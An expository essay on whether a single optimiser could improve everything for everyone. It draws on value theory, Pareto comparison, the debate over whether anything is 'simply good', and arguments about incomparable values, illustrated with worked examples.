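# Could an optimiser that improves everything for everyone exist?

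## What such an optimiser would have to do

An optimiser is an agent that picks whichever available option ranks highest by some standard. A route planner, for example, ranks routes to the airport by travel time and picks the quickest. The optimiser considered here would improve every field at once, and everyone would gain from what it did. No such agent is known to exist, but it is a useful test case because utopian writers and some moral theorists assume that questions of value have a perfect answer, and this agent would act on that answer without error.

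Value theorists ask what "better" means, and social choice theorists ask how to get from the interests of many people to one ranking of outcomes. Researchers who write goals for AI systems have run into both questions as engineering problems.

### Four claims in one description

The description contains four claims, which can come apart:

- There is one relation, "better", that holds across all outcomes, so that a cured disease, a finished symphony and a fair trial all have a place in the same order.
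- Each of the agent's acts is all-improving: it makes things better in every respect that matters and worse in none.
- Each act is universally beneficial: it leaves every affected being better off, or at least none worse off.
- There is a best outcome for the agent to aim at.

A person can benefit from a change that doesn't improve everything she cares about. *A Framework for Utopia* (2023), the Fraser Institute's summary of the philosopher Robert Nozick's writing on ideal societies, gives the example of a gym membership. The member would prefer to pay less or nothing, but she joins because the gym is worth more to her than the money. She and the owner are both better off overall, even though she has less money. An optimiser that arranged only bargains like this would benefit everyone without improving everything.

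There can be a best outcome even when the others are not fully ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a person who knows she prefers one of five objects to the other four. She can choose well without ranking those four. Similarly, Ralf Bader writes in *The Framework for Utopia*, an essay on Nozick, that people can agree on which institutions are best while disagreeing about how to rank the rest. A complete ranking also does not guarantee a best outcome. Whole numbers can all be ranked by size, for example, but there is no largest one. Bader notes that Nozick's model of utopia presupposes an upper limit to how good a world can get. Without some such limit, an agent could rank every outcome and still have no best one to choose.

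### Scores, rankings and Pareto improvements

An objective function is a rule that gives each option a score. A shopper who sorts kettles by price is using one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible plans or outputs for those that score high on an objective function explicitly represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser under this definition because it doesn't search through anything. The optimiser was the person who searched through possible designs for one that worked.

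Scores produce a ranking with two convenient properties. The ranking is complete: of any two options, one is better or they are exactly equal, as any two kettles differ in price or cost the same. It is also transitive: if the red kettle is no dearer than the blue one, and the blue one is no dearer than the white one, then the red kettle is no dearer than the white one. With ≽ for "at least as good as", the two conditions are:

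- Completeness: for all x and y, x ≽ y or y ≽ x.
- Transitivity: for all x, y and z, if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.

*Rationality Preferences and Utility Theory* illustrates transitivity with Yolanda, who ought to prefer cherries to strawberries if she prefers cherries to blueberries and blueberries to strawberries. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates a failure of completeness with a person who cannot say whether she would prefer the destruction of the pyramids at Giza or the extinction of the giant panda. In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley (2019) treats objective functions in the strict sense as rankings that cover every pair of outcomes, and contrasts them with partial orders, which leave some pairs unranked.

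An optimiser can't use a ranking that runs in a circle, because such a ranking has no top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for any exchange she likes. She starts with A, trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She prefers each new stamp to the one she gave up, yet she ends up with A again, thirty cents poorer. The example relies on disputable assumptions about money, above all that she will always pay a little for a stamp she prefers. But even if the exchanges are free, she prefers another stamp to whichever one she holds.

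Some outcomes can be compared without scores. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and no one worse off. For example, two children make a Pareto improvement when they swap an apple for a packet of crisps and each prefers what the other had. It is hard to deny that a change is for the better when everyone gains. Eckersley counts it as a problem for a ranking if it can place one population above another of the same size when every person in the first is less happy than their counterpart in the second. However, Pareto comparison cannot rank changes that help one person and hurt another, which include most political decisions.

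### Three ways the agent could fail to exist

An agent that maximises some ranking is easy to describe. Hubinger and colleagues point out that if we infer objectives from behaviour, even a brick arguably has one, since it maximises a score that is 1 for doing exactly what the brick does and 0 for anything else. A real optimiser with a silly goal is not much harder to describe. A programmer could write one that ranks outcomes by the number of red doors in them. But there may be no ranking that deserves the name "general improvement", and there are three different reasons why that could be so.

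The description of such an optimiser might be contradictory, like that of a round square. More power would not help anyone make a round square, because nothing would count as making one. The same would be true of the optimiser if two of its requirements excluded each other, for instance if each act had to increase two goods and more of one always meant less of the other. The philosopher David Sidorsky (1992) distinguishes an incoherent ideal from a coherent one that is out of practical reach, and applies this distinction to the idea of a single perfect society. That idea is incoherent if the society must contain values that exclude one another.

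The description might instead be undefined, in that no fact settles what would count as success. Ruth Chang, in *Introduction*, the essay that opens a 1997 collection on comparing values, holds that things can be compared only in some respect. One rod can be greater than another in length or in mass, but it cannot be just greater. A worker told only to fetch "the greater rod" could not work out which one to bring, however skilled or hardworking. Chang considers the claim that philosophy is better than pushpin, a children's game, incomplete in the same way until someone adds what it is better for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives the example of one career that is clearly better than another for financial stability, though the two are incomparable in the sense of purpose they would bring, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If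 Chang is right, the instruction to "make everything better" is incomplete until someone specifies in what respect.

Finally, the agent might be possible in principle but beyond anyone's power or knowledge. Perfect chess is like this. The rules determine which moves are best in every position, so "always play a best move" is consistent and well defined, but nobody can work out what it requires across the whole game. Nozick's more basic doubt is whether any one pattern of society is ideal for all people, but he also raises an objection of this kind. In the passages that the Fraser Institute quotes, he says that even if there were such a pattern, a planner would be very unlikely to arrive at it by design.

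An agent with a gap in its ranking may not be able to tell whether its goal is undefined or just unknown, since in either case it cannot say which option is better. The *Preferences* entry distinguishes three possible sources of the gap. Sometimes a complete ranking exists, and more observation or reflection would reveal it. Sometimes several rankings could fill the gap, and nothing determines which is correct. In other cases, the options have advantages that the agent cannot compare on a common scale, as with the pyramids and the panda.

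The remedy depends on which problem the optimiser faces. Of the problems on this list, greater intelligence and power can fix only ignorance and weakness. If the goal is undefined, somebody has to decide what to count, and the agent then optimises for that decision. If the goal is contradictory, somebody has to give up one of the requirements.

### Ana and Ben

The readings of "improve" can diverge widely even when the agent knows everything relevant. Suppose its choice affects two people, Ana and Ben, and numbers measure how well each of their lives goes. The agent can keep the status quo, S, or move to P, Q or R.

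| Option | Ana | Ben | Total | Compared with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 2 | 4 | (status quo) |
| P | 3 | 3 | 6 | both gain 1 |
| Q | 7 | 1 | 8 | Ana gains 5, Ben loses 1 |
| R | 3 | 4 | 7 | Ana gains 1, Ben gains 2 |

An agent that maximises total welfare picks Q. It has a complete ranking (Q, then R, P and S) and a best option, so it satisfies two of the claims in the description, but choosing Q leaves Ben worse off. Only P and R benefit both people compared with S.

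Pareto comparison gives yet another result. R beats P because Ben does better in R and Ana does no worse, and both P and R beat S. Q neither beats nor is beaten by any other option, because Ana does better in Q than in any other option and Ben does worse. Q and R are therefore both unbeaten, which choice theory calls maximal, but neither is optimal because neither beats the other. An unbeaten option also need not be an improvement. No option beats Q, but moving from S to Q is not a Pareto improvement because it makes Ben worse off.

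The starting point also matters. If the world had begun at Q, every available move would make Ana worse off, so an agent committed to making nobody worse off would leave Ben at 1 permanently. Maximising the total doesn't depend on the starting point, but it requires a common scale for the two lives, which Pareto comparison does not. Suppose one unit on Ana's scale is worth only half a unit on Ben's. The total for Q then falls to 4.5 and the total for R to 5.5, so the agent that maximises the total switches to R, even though every Pareto comparison is unchanged.

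Three agents told to "improve the lives of Ana and Ben" could therefore choose different outcomes without any of them being mistaken about the facts. One would choose Q, another would choose R, and a third, which aims only to benefit both, could stop at P.

The table does not show how often such conflicts arise. If we added an option that gave Ana and Ben 8 each, the disagreement would disappear, because that option would have the largest total, benefit both people, and beat every other option by Pareto comparison. Anyone who believes in an optimiser that benefits everyone and always reaches the best outcome must assume that it will find or create such an option every time. This is a very strong assumption about the world, though not obviously a contradictory one.

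### Two senses of a perfect solution

In the strict sense, a perfect solution to a question of value sacrifices nothing of worth. None of the four options in the table is perfect in this sense, because it would have to give Ana the 7 she gets from Q and Ben the 4 he gets from R. In a weaker sense, a perfect solution is the best attainable answer, even if it sacrifices something of worth. Q is perfect in this weaker sense for someone who accepts total welfare as the standard.

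Nozick denies that a society could realise all social and political goods at once, and then asks what the best possible world that everyone could live in would be. Bader points out that, on Nozick's model, there can be worlds that are best by the standards of the people who live in them, while no world is best for everyone or best without qualification. Isaiah Berlin, in an address that The New York Review of Books printed in 1988, likewise called the harmony of all good things incoherent, and then asked what was the best that people could do without it.

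The argument that goods conflict counts only against perfection in the strict sense. Even if no society can have complete liberty and complete equality together, some mixture of the two may still be the best available. Arguments about ranking differ in which senses they affect. A proof that there is no best option would defeat both senses, because a solution that sacrificed nothing would also be the best attainable. But doubt about whether one good can outweigh another does not count against the strict sense, because an option that sacrifices nothing requires no weighing. If Ana and Ben can have 8 each, we can see that they should take it without comparing her welfare with his.

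## Whether anything is simply better

An agent that aims at improvement in general needs some outcomes to be better simpliciter, meaning better without qualification and not just better for someone or better as a thing of some kind. The English philosopher G. E. Moore built his ethics on this idea in *Principia Ethica* (1903). *Simply Good*, Tucker's defence of Moore, quotes a summary of Moore's view by its best-known recent critic, Judith Jarvis Thomson. According to her summary, some things are good and others are not, so there is a property of goodness, and therefore also a relation of being better. A person ought then to do whatever will leave the world better than anything else she could do.

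Anyone who always did her duty, as Moore understood it, would be an optimiser choosing among whole worlds. Moore's view is consequentialist, meaning that it judges acts by their results. Most of his critics accept that some worlds are better than others and deny only that we must always bring about the best one. Thomson and the British philosopher Philippa Foot objected to the idea of goodness that the view starts from, and if they are right, Moore's agent has nothing to maximise.

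### "Red car" and "good car"

Both of them drew on Peter Geach's *Good and Evil* (1956), which distinguishes predicative adjectives, like "red", from attributive ones, like "good". "That is a red car" makes two claims, that the thing is red and that it is a car, and two observers could establish them separately. One could see from far off that it is red, and a colour-blind friend with sharper eyes could see that it is a car. Nobody could find out that something is a good car this way, because there is no separate fact of its being good for the first observer to report. "Big" is attributive too. If a big flea were simply a flea and big, it would also be a big animal, since fleas are animals.

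Geach concludes that nothing is just good or just bad, only a good or bad so-and-so. When "good" stands alone, the listener has to supply a noun. This does not make goodness a matter of taste. Geach compares "good" with "the square of". There is no single number that we can multiply every number by to get its square, but each number has a definite square. In the same way, good knives and good stomachs have no one feature in common, but anyone who knows what a knife is for can work out what a good one is like.

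The word "event" is too empty to set a standard for good and bad, as "knife" does. Geach's example is the murder of Julius Caesar. As something that befell a living creature, the murder was bad. But Caesar wanted people to worship him as a god, and for such a man it was a good fate. It was also an act by the murderers, and we can ask whether they acted well or badly. Geach thinks it senseless to ask whether it was also a good or bad event.

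Thomson restated the test as one about inference. A red thing that is a car must be a red car, but a good tennis player who also plays chess need not be a good chess player. She held that a thing can be good only in some way. The ways in her *On Some Ways in Which A Thing Can be Good* include being good at an activity, such as dancing. Food can also be good for cats, and a textbook can be good to use in teaching logic. In *Goodness and Advice*, which grew out of lectures she gave at Princeton in 1999, Thomson applied this view to Moore's agent. She concluded that the instruction to bring about the "most good" is meaningless, so someone who receives it gets no advice, rather than bad advice.

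Foot was more willing to call outcomes good. According to the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve, she returned the phrase "a good state of affairs" to its everyday use, which is to describe the kinds of things a benevolent person should want. The end of a famine, for example, is a good state of affairs because a benevolent person should want it. Foot doubted that we understand the question of how good a state of affairs is outside this setting. An agent could still rank some outcomes by what a benevolent person would want, but benevolence is only one virtue, and that ranking need not determine what a just person may do.

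### What the argument says about an agent told to improve the world

Applied to the optimiser, the argument runs as follows:

1. "Good" and "better" always need completing, with a kind of thing, a purpose or someone who benefits.
2. If they always need completing, there is no property of being simply good and no relation of being simply better.
3. "World", "outcome" and "event" are too empty to complete them.
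4. So an agent told to "make the world better" has no target until someone says better for whom, or for what.

A mechanic told to "make the car better" knows what to work on if he knows what the car is used for. The world has no use, so an optimiser told to "make the world better" would have an undefined goal, like the worker sent to fetch "the greater rod". The instruction may sound complete because it has the same form as the one about the car.

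Many optimisers are compatible with this argument. Almotahari and Hosein (2014), in *Is anything just plain good?*, accept the sceptical conclusion but point out that someone could still tell us to maximise total pleasure, since we can say what pleasure is without mentioning goodness. An agent given that instruction would have a definite goal, but whoever gave it could not defend it by saying that a world with more pleasure is simply better.

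### Missiles and fame

Geach's test shows that "good" is attributive in "good car", but not that it is attributive everywhere. Pigden, in *Geach on 'Good'* (1990), gives the example of someone who believes that a nuclear missile is an excellent missile and also that it is bad, even extremely evil. She does not mean that it is bad as a missile. She could hardly mean that it is bad as an artefact either, because "artefact" either sets no standard, like "event", or sets a standard of efficiency, which the missile meets. The natural reading is that she thinks it simply bad.

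"Famous" has both uses. A famous philatelist may be unknown to everyone except stamp collectors, but Muhammad Ali was simply famous. Thomson rejected the comparison with "good", arguing that to be simply famous is to be well known, but that we have no similar account of being simply good. Tucker replies that this is circular, because Thomson first denied that there is a property of being simply good because "good" has no such use, and then denied that "good" has such a use because there is no such property. Although Almotahari and Hosein share Thomson's conclusion, they add that we cannot define truth or existence in other terms either, and we do not infer that these words are unintelligible.

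Tucker also thinks that Thomson attacked a property Moore did not need, one shared by all things that are good in any way. If "good" named that property, everything would have it, since even a thing with no other merits would be a good example of a thing with no other merits. By similar reasoning everything would also be bad, and there would be no amount of goodness to increase. But Moore wrote that "good" stands for several properties, of which he meant one, intrinsic goodness. It depends only on a thing's own nature, so a thing would keep it even if nothing else existed.

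Intrinsic goodness is still goodness without reference to a person, purpose or kind. Tucker admits that Moore does not define it, but argues that every theory has some undefined terms and that we should judge this term by how well Moore's whole theory works. That is a fair way to assess a theory, but it does not give the optimiser a ranking. The optimiser could learn from Moore's principles that a symphony's intrinsic value does not vary with its surroundings, but not whether the symphony has more of this value than a fair trial does.

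A broader doubt is whether the meanings of words can settle what exists. *Thomson and the Semantic Argument against Consequentialism* (2003) sets out a largely parallel argument against pure obligation, the idea that we ought to do some things whatever our purposes. If "good" always means good in some way, perhaps "ought" always means ought for some end. This would be awkward for Thomson, who holds that we ought above all to avoid injustice. The paper concludes that the meanings of words neither rule out pure goodness nor guarantee it.

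Even if ordinary English has no word for simple goodness, a theorist might invent one. The philosopher Richard Arneson compares this to Einstein's need for new concepts to state his theories. On this proposal, we could call the property Moore had in mind "good\*" and tell the optimiser to maximise it.

### The rebuilt argument

These replies allow their supporters to accept what Geach said about "good car" and keep the property of goodness. Almotahari and Hosein try to close off that position. They argue that:

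- If there is a property of being simply good, we can think about it.
- If we can think about it, we can use "good" to express it, as in "Pleasure is good."
- If we can use "good" to express it there, we can also do so in front of a noun, as in "Pleasure is a good sensation."
- But "good" never expresses it in front of a noun.

It follows that there is no such property. A comparison with "famous" supports the last premise. Suppose the tennis champion Roger Federer plays a little chess. If a speaker called him a famous chess player and added that he is not famous for his chess, we would understand that he is famous and that he plays chess. Suppose also that Tomás de Torquemada, who ran the Spanish Inquisition in the fifteenth century, was good at torturing people and played chess. If a speaker called him a good chess player and added that he was not good as a chess player, she would contradict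 herself.

This version starts from phrases in which "good" comes with a noun, and most critics agree with Geach about those. It no longer assumes that "good" needs a noun even when it stands alone. It also gives an answer to Arneson, because if the property does not exist, there is nothing for "good\*" to name. Arneson could insist that the property exists and that English just has no word for it, but Almotahari and Hosein find this hard to believe. Nobody had a word for the Higgs boson before particle physics because nobody could observe one. But ordinary people supposedly notice goodness in love and pleasure and act on it every day, so it would be strange if they had never found a word for it.

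The step from "Pleasure is good" to "Pleasure is a good sensation" is doubtful, because some English adjectives change their meaning in front of a noun. "The plumber is sorry" means that he regrets something, but "He is a sorry plumber" means that he is a pitiful one, and adding that he is not sorry as a plumber does not restore the sense of regret. If the step were valid for every adjective, we could prove in the same way that nobody ever regrets anything. "Good" may also lose one of its senses in front of a noun. Pigden similarly suggests that when we put "good" next to a noun like "missile", we normally mean good by the standard for missiles, so a speaker who meant simply good would mislead people.

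But "sorry" may just be a word with two meanings, like "bank". Geach thought it unlikely that "good" was ambiguous in that way, because the ancient Greek word for "good" had the same range of uses. So anyone who thinks "good" has two senses needs to explain what connects them.

The claim that the kind "world" sets no standard of goodness is much less controversial. If it did set one, the optimiser could avoid the whole dispute by treating worlds as one more kind of thing, with better and worse examples. Almotahari and Hosein argue that being good as a world would not yield a ranking. The tennis player Pete Sampras was more famous as a tennis player than the novelist David Foster Wallace, but neither was more famous as an object, because nothing counts as being famous as an object. They think the same is true of being good as a possible world. Tucker, who is on Moore's side, agrees that we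 cannot see how the kind "world" would set a standard. An optimiser that ranks worlds therefore needs either a relation of being simply better or a standard from somewhere else.

### Reasons to prefer

Pigden connects the two senses of "good" through the idea of a requirement. A good knife does what we require of knives, and a good thing meets whatever requirements apply to things in general. Some requirements come from particular people, as when financiers call a counter-revolution good because it satisfied theirs. But an agent that improved the world without qualification would need requirements that do not come from anyone in particular. Pigden thinks we can understand talk of such requirements but that none exist. On his view, moral judgements are mostly false, as claims about phlogiston are. If he is right, the optimiser's instruction would be meaningful, but no outcome could fulfil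 it.

*In defence of good simpliciter* (Cosker-Rowland, 2015) instead connects the senses of "good" through reasons. If something is simply good, everyone has reason to respond to it positively, for instance by wanting, admiring or protecting it. If it is good for Ana, everyone who cares about Ana has such a reason. If it is a good knife, people who want a knife have such a reason. This explains why we use one word in all three cases, and it does so without reducing any of them to another.

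Many philosophers go further and define a good thing as one that there is sufficient reason to respond to positively. A matching definition would make x better than y if everyone has sufficient reason to prefer x to y. Telling an agent to "make the world better" would then mean telling it to bring about what everyone has most reason to prefer. The definition would have to exclude some reasons. If a tyrant threatened to torture anyone who did not prefer that a city burn, everyone would have a reason to prefer it, but that would not make a burning city better than a safe one.

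A larger difficulty is that people may have reasons to prefer different things. Ana seems to have reason to prefer the option that gives her 7 and Ben 1, while Ben has reason to prefer one that gives him more. If they have no other reasons, neither outcome is better under the definition. Its supporters can answer that Ana and Ben also have reasons that do not depend on who they are, and that these favour the same outcome. Whether such reasons exist is a substantive question in ethics that the definition does not settle. But we can understand the question, which weakens the claim that "better" without qualification is meaningless.

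Cosker-Rowland's main case against the sceptics begins with a presumption in favour of simple goodness. People argue about whether democracy has any value beyond its benefits to individuals, and whether it is good to punish a wrongdoer when the punishment helps nobody. If nothing could be simply good, both disputes would be confused or already settled. People outside philosophy also say that it was good that the United Kingdom pardoned Alan Turing, or that it would be good if the United States apologised for slavery, and they do not seem to mean only that someone would benefit. Sceptics can translate many of these remarks into claims about what is good for someone, but given the presumption, they must give a reason for doing so, and Cosker-Rowland argues that no such reason succeeds.

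One reason Thomson gives is that we have no grasp of what it takes to be simply good, whereas anyone who knows what a ham sandwich is can tell what a good one would be like. Cosker-Rowland replies that people disagree just as much about what makes a good person or a good film, and Thomson accepts both as ordinary ways of being good. Foot suspected that simple goodness would have to be goodness from the point of view of the universe, with no connection to human concerns. Cosker-Rowland answers that things might be simply good because people would judge them so in ideal conditions. Their goodness would then depend on human judgement without being goodness only for the people who judge.

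Richard Kraut, another sceptic, accepts that claims about simple goodness make sense but thinks that they are all false. Suppose smoking will cause someone pain. If the pain is both bad for her and simply bad, she seems to have two objections to smoking, but we would recognise only one. Kraut infers that simple goodness and badness never give us reasons, and that the best explanation is that nothing is simply good or bad. Cosker-Rowland replies with an example from Derek Parfit. If a medicine is the best because it is the safest and the most effective, its being the best is not a third reason to take it. Likewise, the smoker's pain is the reason, and "bad for her" and "simply bad" are two ways of pointing to it. An optimiser that followed this rule would count Ana's pleasure only once, even if it were both good for her and simply good.

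If simple goodness matters to the optimiser's choices, it should be easiest to see in cases where almost no individual benefits. Cosker-Rowland imagines a rainforest whose survival would benefit only one evil person, whom nobody cares about, and thinks that we would still have reason to hope it survives. Someone who does not share this reaction can keep Kraut's view. Kraut also argues, case by case, that equality, pleasure, beauty, biodiversity and love are not simply good. Cosker-Rowland sets these arguments aside and does not discuss Almotahari and Hosein's. So even if the defence succeeds against the arguments it covers, it shows only that the optimiser's goal may be intelligible, not that any outcome is in fact simply better than another.

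### Better of its kind, and better for someone

A sceptic about simple goodness could still let the optimiser improve each thing by the standard of its kind, making better knives and better hospitals. But Geach's own examples of good things include good burglars and good cut-throats, and Pigden's missile is good of its kind, so the optimiser would improve these as well. To leave them out, it would need a standard for which kinds of thing to improve, and the kinds do not supply one.

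"Better for someone" is more promising. Thomson and Kraut both accept that things can be good for people, and an act that benefits everyone requires nothing more. However, the optimiser would have to give up improvements that benefit nobody. It could count a symphony only for the pleasure it gives listeners, and a fair trial only for what it does for the people involved. Someone who thinks the rainforest in Cosker-Rowland's example is worth saving would say that the optimiser overlooks something of value.

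Almotahari and Hosein doubt that "better for people" could play the role that Moore gave to "better". Suppose you are on a boat with four people who are starving to death and will survive only if you give up your life. Even if your sacrifice would be better for the group, it is not odd to say that you need not make it, or that you must not kill a sixth person to save the four. Many people find it much harder to say that you may refuse to do what would be simply better. An optimiser that maximised what is better for people might therefore do things that people could reasonably forbid, and it could not justify this by saying that the result was simply better.

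The ranking also has a gap, because in the earlier table Q is better for Ana and R is better for Ben. Almotahari and Hosein report that, according to some philosophers, one world is better for people than another only if it is a Pareto improvement. On that view, neither Q nor R is better for the two of them together. Others would add up the gains and losses, which requires a rule for combining benefits to different people. Facts about what is better for each of them do not determine that rule. The optimiser also could not choose a rule by checking which one leads to better outcomes overall, because it needs the rule to tell which outcomes are better.

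## Many goods and whether they can be ranked

Even if the sceptics are wrong and some outcomes are simply better than others, the ranking of outcomes may be incomplete. A cured disease may be better than an uncured one, and a great symphony better than a dull one, even if nothing determines how the cure compares with the symphony. Many philosophers expect gaps like this because they are pluralists, who think there are several basic values that do not reduce to one. But having several basic values does not guarantee gaps, which can also occur when there is only one.

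### Plurality, units and gaps

Pluralists often say that values are "incommensurable". Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and incomparability)*, notes that philosophers have used this word for many loosely related ideas. Literally, it means that two things have no common unit of measurement. Andersson and Herlitz, who edited a book on the subject, instead use it for options when we cannot determine whether one is better than, worse than or equal to the other. That is closer to incomparability, where none of these three relations holds.

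Even if there are several basic values, they could still have a common unit. Running and throwing are different abilities, but decathlon scoring tables convert every time and distance into points. Similarly, a pluralist could think that knowledge and pleasure are both basic and that there is a correct rate of exchange between them, although nobody has found one.

Ranking doesn't require a unit either. A child can prefer bananas to apples without measuring either fruit. Outcomes can even be ranked completely by two values that have no rate of exchange. A dictionary orders words by their first letter, and by their second only when the first letters match. An optimiser could similarly rank outcomes by justice, and by beauty only when two outcomes were equally just. No gain in beauty would then make up for the slightest loss of justice. Many people would think this a bad ranking, but it would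 be complete.

Some comparisons need no weighing. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of value*, defend the principle that one thing is better overall than another if it is better along one dimension of value and at least as good along all the others. This is like a Pareto improvement, with values in place of people. An optimiser could use the principle to approve any change that was better along some dimensions and worse along none, but not to rank a change that increased knowledge but reduced pleasure.

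Gaps can also appear when there is only one value. *The case for comparability* (Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl 2022) quotes a passage in which Derek Parfit denied that there are precise truths about whether one of two painful ordeals would be worse when they differ greatly in duration and intensity. Someone who thinks that pain is the only bad thing still has to compare these ordeals. She could multiply intensity by duration, so that six hours at intensity 1 are as bad as one hour at intensity 6. Someone else who shares her view could square the intensity first, which would make the short ordeal six times as bad. Their agreement that only pain matters does not settle which of them is right.

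The economist John Maynard Keynes described the same difficulty with probability, which is not a value. Scientists might support one generalisation with more experiments and another with more carefully varied ones, while a third is wider in scope. Keynes thought there was no answer to which was the most probable. These cases all involve several dimensions with no settled weights, and a single value can have several dimensions.

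### The clarinettist's pay rise

The best-known argument for incomparability starts from a small improvement. Ronald de Sousa used it in 1974 against the assumption that preferences are complete, and the legal philosopher Joseph Raz applied it to value in 1985. Chang later adapted Raz's example, which concerns a career as a clarinettist and a career as a lawyer. Her version, as Dorr and colleagues reconstruct it, has three premises:

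1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The clarinet career with ten dollars more in salary is better than the clarinet career without it.
3. The clarinet career with ten dollars more is still not better than the law career.

Suppose the two original careers were equally good. Anything better than one would then be better than the other. The better-paid clarinet career is better than the original clarinet career, so it would also be better than the law career, which contradicts the third premise. The original careers are therefore not equally good, and since neither is better than the other, none of the three usual relations holds between them.

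The premises are plausible only if the careers differ in many ways. If the choice were between two law firms with the same work, hours and colleagues, ten dollars might well settle it. Ten dollars doesn't seem to settle the choice between law and music, because the uncertainty about how to weigh their advantages is much larger than that.

A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose that only pay and meaning matter, that each career has a score for both, and that any weight on pay from 40 to 50 per cent is acceptable, with the rest on meaning.

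| Career | Pay | Meaning | Overall, pay at 40% | Overall, pay at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Clarinet | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Clarinet with a pay rise | 4.1 | 8 | 6.44 | 6.05 |

The pay rise improves the clarinet career whatever the weights, but with or without it, the clarinet career beats law when pay has 40 per cent of the weight and loses to it when pay has 50 per cent. The clarinettist's pay would have to be above 5 for her career to beat law on every acceptable weighting, and below 3 for it to lose on every one. Real careers are harder to compare, because there may be no agreed way to score meaning.

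### Four explanations

Raz accepted the argument's conclusion that the careers are incomparable. In the model, one career would then be better than another only if it scored higher on every acceptable weighting, and when the weightings disagreed, there would be no further fact about which was better. The optimiser's target would therefore leave some options unranked. Learning more about law and music would not settle their ranking, because the agent could know everything about both careers and still find that neither was better.

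Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, denies that any two bearers of value are incomparable. She accepts that neither career is better than the other and that they are not equally good, but thinks they can still be compared, because they can be on a par. Parity is a fourth relation, besides the usual better, worse and equal.

Chang's argument for parity compares artists. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems to have been more creative, and making one of them slightly more creative would not change this. Chang imagines a chain of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly worse than the one before. The last is so bad that Mozart is clearly better, so the two are comparable. The next sculptor up the chain is only slightly better in one respect, and Chang thinks such a small difference cannot make two comparable artists incomparable. If we repeat this step up the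 chain to Michelangelo, Mozart is comparable with him too. Since none of the three usual relations holds between them, there must be a fourth.

This reasoning resembles the ancient paradox of the heap. Removing one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but it does not follow that a single grain is a heap. A defender of incomparability can therefore say that comparability ends somewhere along the chain, even though nobody can say where.

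If Chang is right, every pair of options is comparable, but the optimiser still cannot give each option a score. If law and the clarinet had the same score, the ten-dollar rise would put the clarinet ahead, and if they had different scores, one would already be better. An agent that searches for the highest score therefore cannot treat two options as on a par.

John Broome's explanation, in the 1997 collection that Chang edited, is that "better" is vague. Which career is better is unsettled in the same way as whether a man with thinning hair is bald. If the clarinettist's pay rises gradually from very low to very high, law is better at the start and the clarinet is better at the end, with a zone in between where neither is clearly better. This zone has blurred edges, because no particular dollar seems to make the clarinet the better career.

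Suppose also that the careers in the middle of the zone are truly incomparable. Near the upper edge there would be salaries at which law is definitely not better and it is unsettled whether the clarinet is. Broome held that if A is not better than B, and it is not definitely false that B is better than A, then B is better than A. The clarinet career would therefore be better at these salaries, which contradicts the claim that this is unsettled. So true incomparability would require sharp edges. Since the edges are blurred, Broome concluded that it is vague throughout the zone which career is better.

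Dorr and colleagues also explain the careers by vagueness, but reject Broome's principle. In their counterexample, a sculptor is soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue. Halfway through, it is unsettled whether the crown is part of the statue, and so whether the statue is heavier than the original bronze. The original bronze is definitely not heavier than the statue, so by Broome's principle the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. The statue would then have to include some of the crown but not all of it, which is plainly false.

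Vagueness would make the optimiser's target imprecise. Each acceptable weighting in the model produces a complete ranking, but there is no definite fact about which one is correct. This also answers the small-improvement argument, because every weighting makes at least one of its premises false. When pay has a weight of 40 per cent, the clarinet career is better than law, and at 50 per cent law is better, so the first premise is false in both cases. The original careers are equal only when the weight on pay is just over 44 per cent. At that weight the pay rise makes the clarinet career better, so the third premise is false.

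A designer could make the boundaries precise by choosing a weight, much as legislatures set an age at which people become adults. But the optimiser would then be following her decision, and a designer who chose a different weight would not be mistaken about the value of music.

The remaining explanation is that one weighting is correct and we do not know which. The optimiser's target would then be complete, and a more intelligent agent might be able to find it, as it might find the best moves in chess. However, the rules of chess determine which moves are best, whereas it is hard to think of anything that could make 44 per cent the right weight for pay and 45 per cent the wrong one.

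### The case for complete comparability

Some philosophers have argued that any two things can be compared with respect to particular kinds of value. Donald Regan, for example, defended this view for "good" in Moore's sense, on the grounds that practical reason requires it. Dorr and colleagues defend a much more general principle about comparative words, which they call Comparability. If it makes sense to ask how tall, funny or good each of two things is, then either one is taller, funnier or better than the other or they are equally so. This does not imply that the Eiffel Tower is taller or shorter than the square root of two, because a number has no height.

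Their evidence is the way people reason with these words. If someone told you that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, you would conclude that Kyle's is better. If the two papers were incomparable, what you heard would be true and your conclusion false. The inference should therefore sound risky whenever papers have different strengths, but it doesn't. We make similar inferences from "no better than" and "no less interesting than", and with invented adjectives whose meaning we don't know. We don't reason this way about every relation. When we hear that a carburettor is not part of a computer, we don't conclude that the computer is part of the carburettor.

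A critic could say that anyone who compares two papers assumes that they are comparable. Dorr and colleagues test this with sentences containing "might", which normally preserve such assumptions. Someone who says "Ryan's Ferrari might be in the garage" still assumes that Ryan has a Ferrari. If the critic is right, someone who says "Taylor's paper might be better than Kyle's" should likewise assume that the papers are comparable. But it would be bizarre to object that the speaker had no right to assume this, even if one paper were better written and the other more accurate.

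Another of their arguments relies on the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't. They call this Strong Monotonicity, and it sounds obvious when applied to careers. Suppose a long series of clarinet careers, each paying ten dollars more than the last, runs from careers that are not good to careers that are. At some point in the series, a career that is not good is followed by one that is. If the small-improvement argument works in general, some law career is incomparable with both. But if that law career is good, it is better than the clarinet career that is not good, and if it is not good, the good clarinet career is better than it. Either way, it is comparable with one of the two, which contradicts the assumption.

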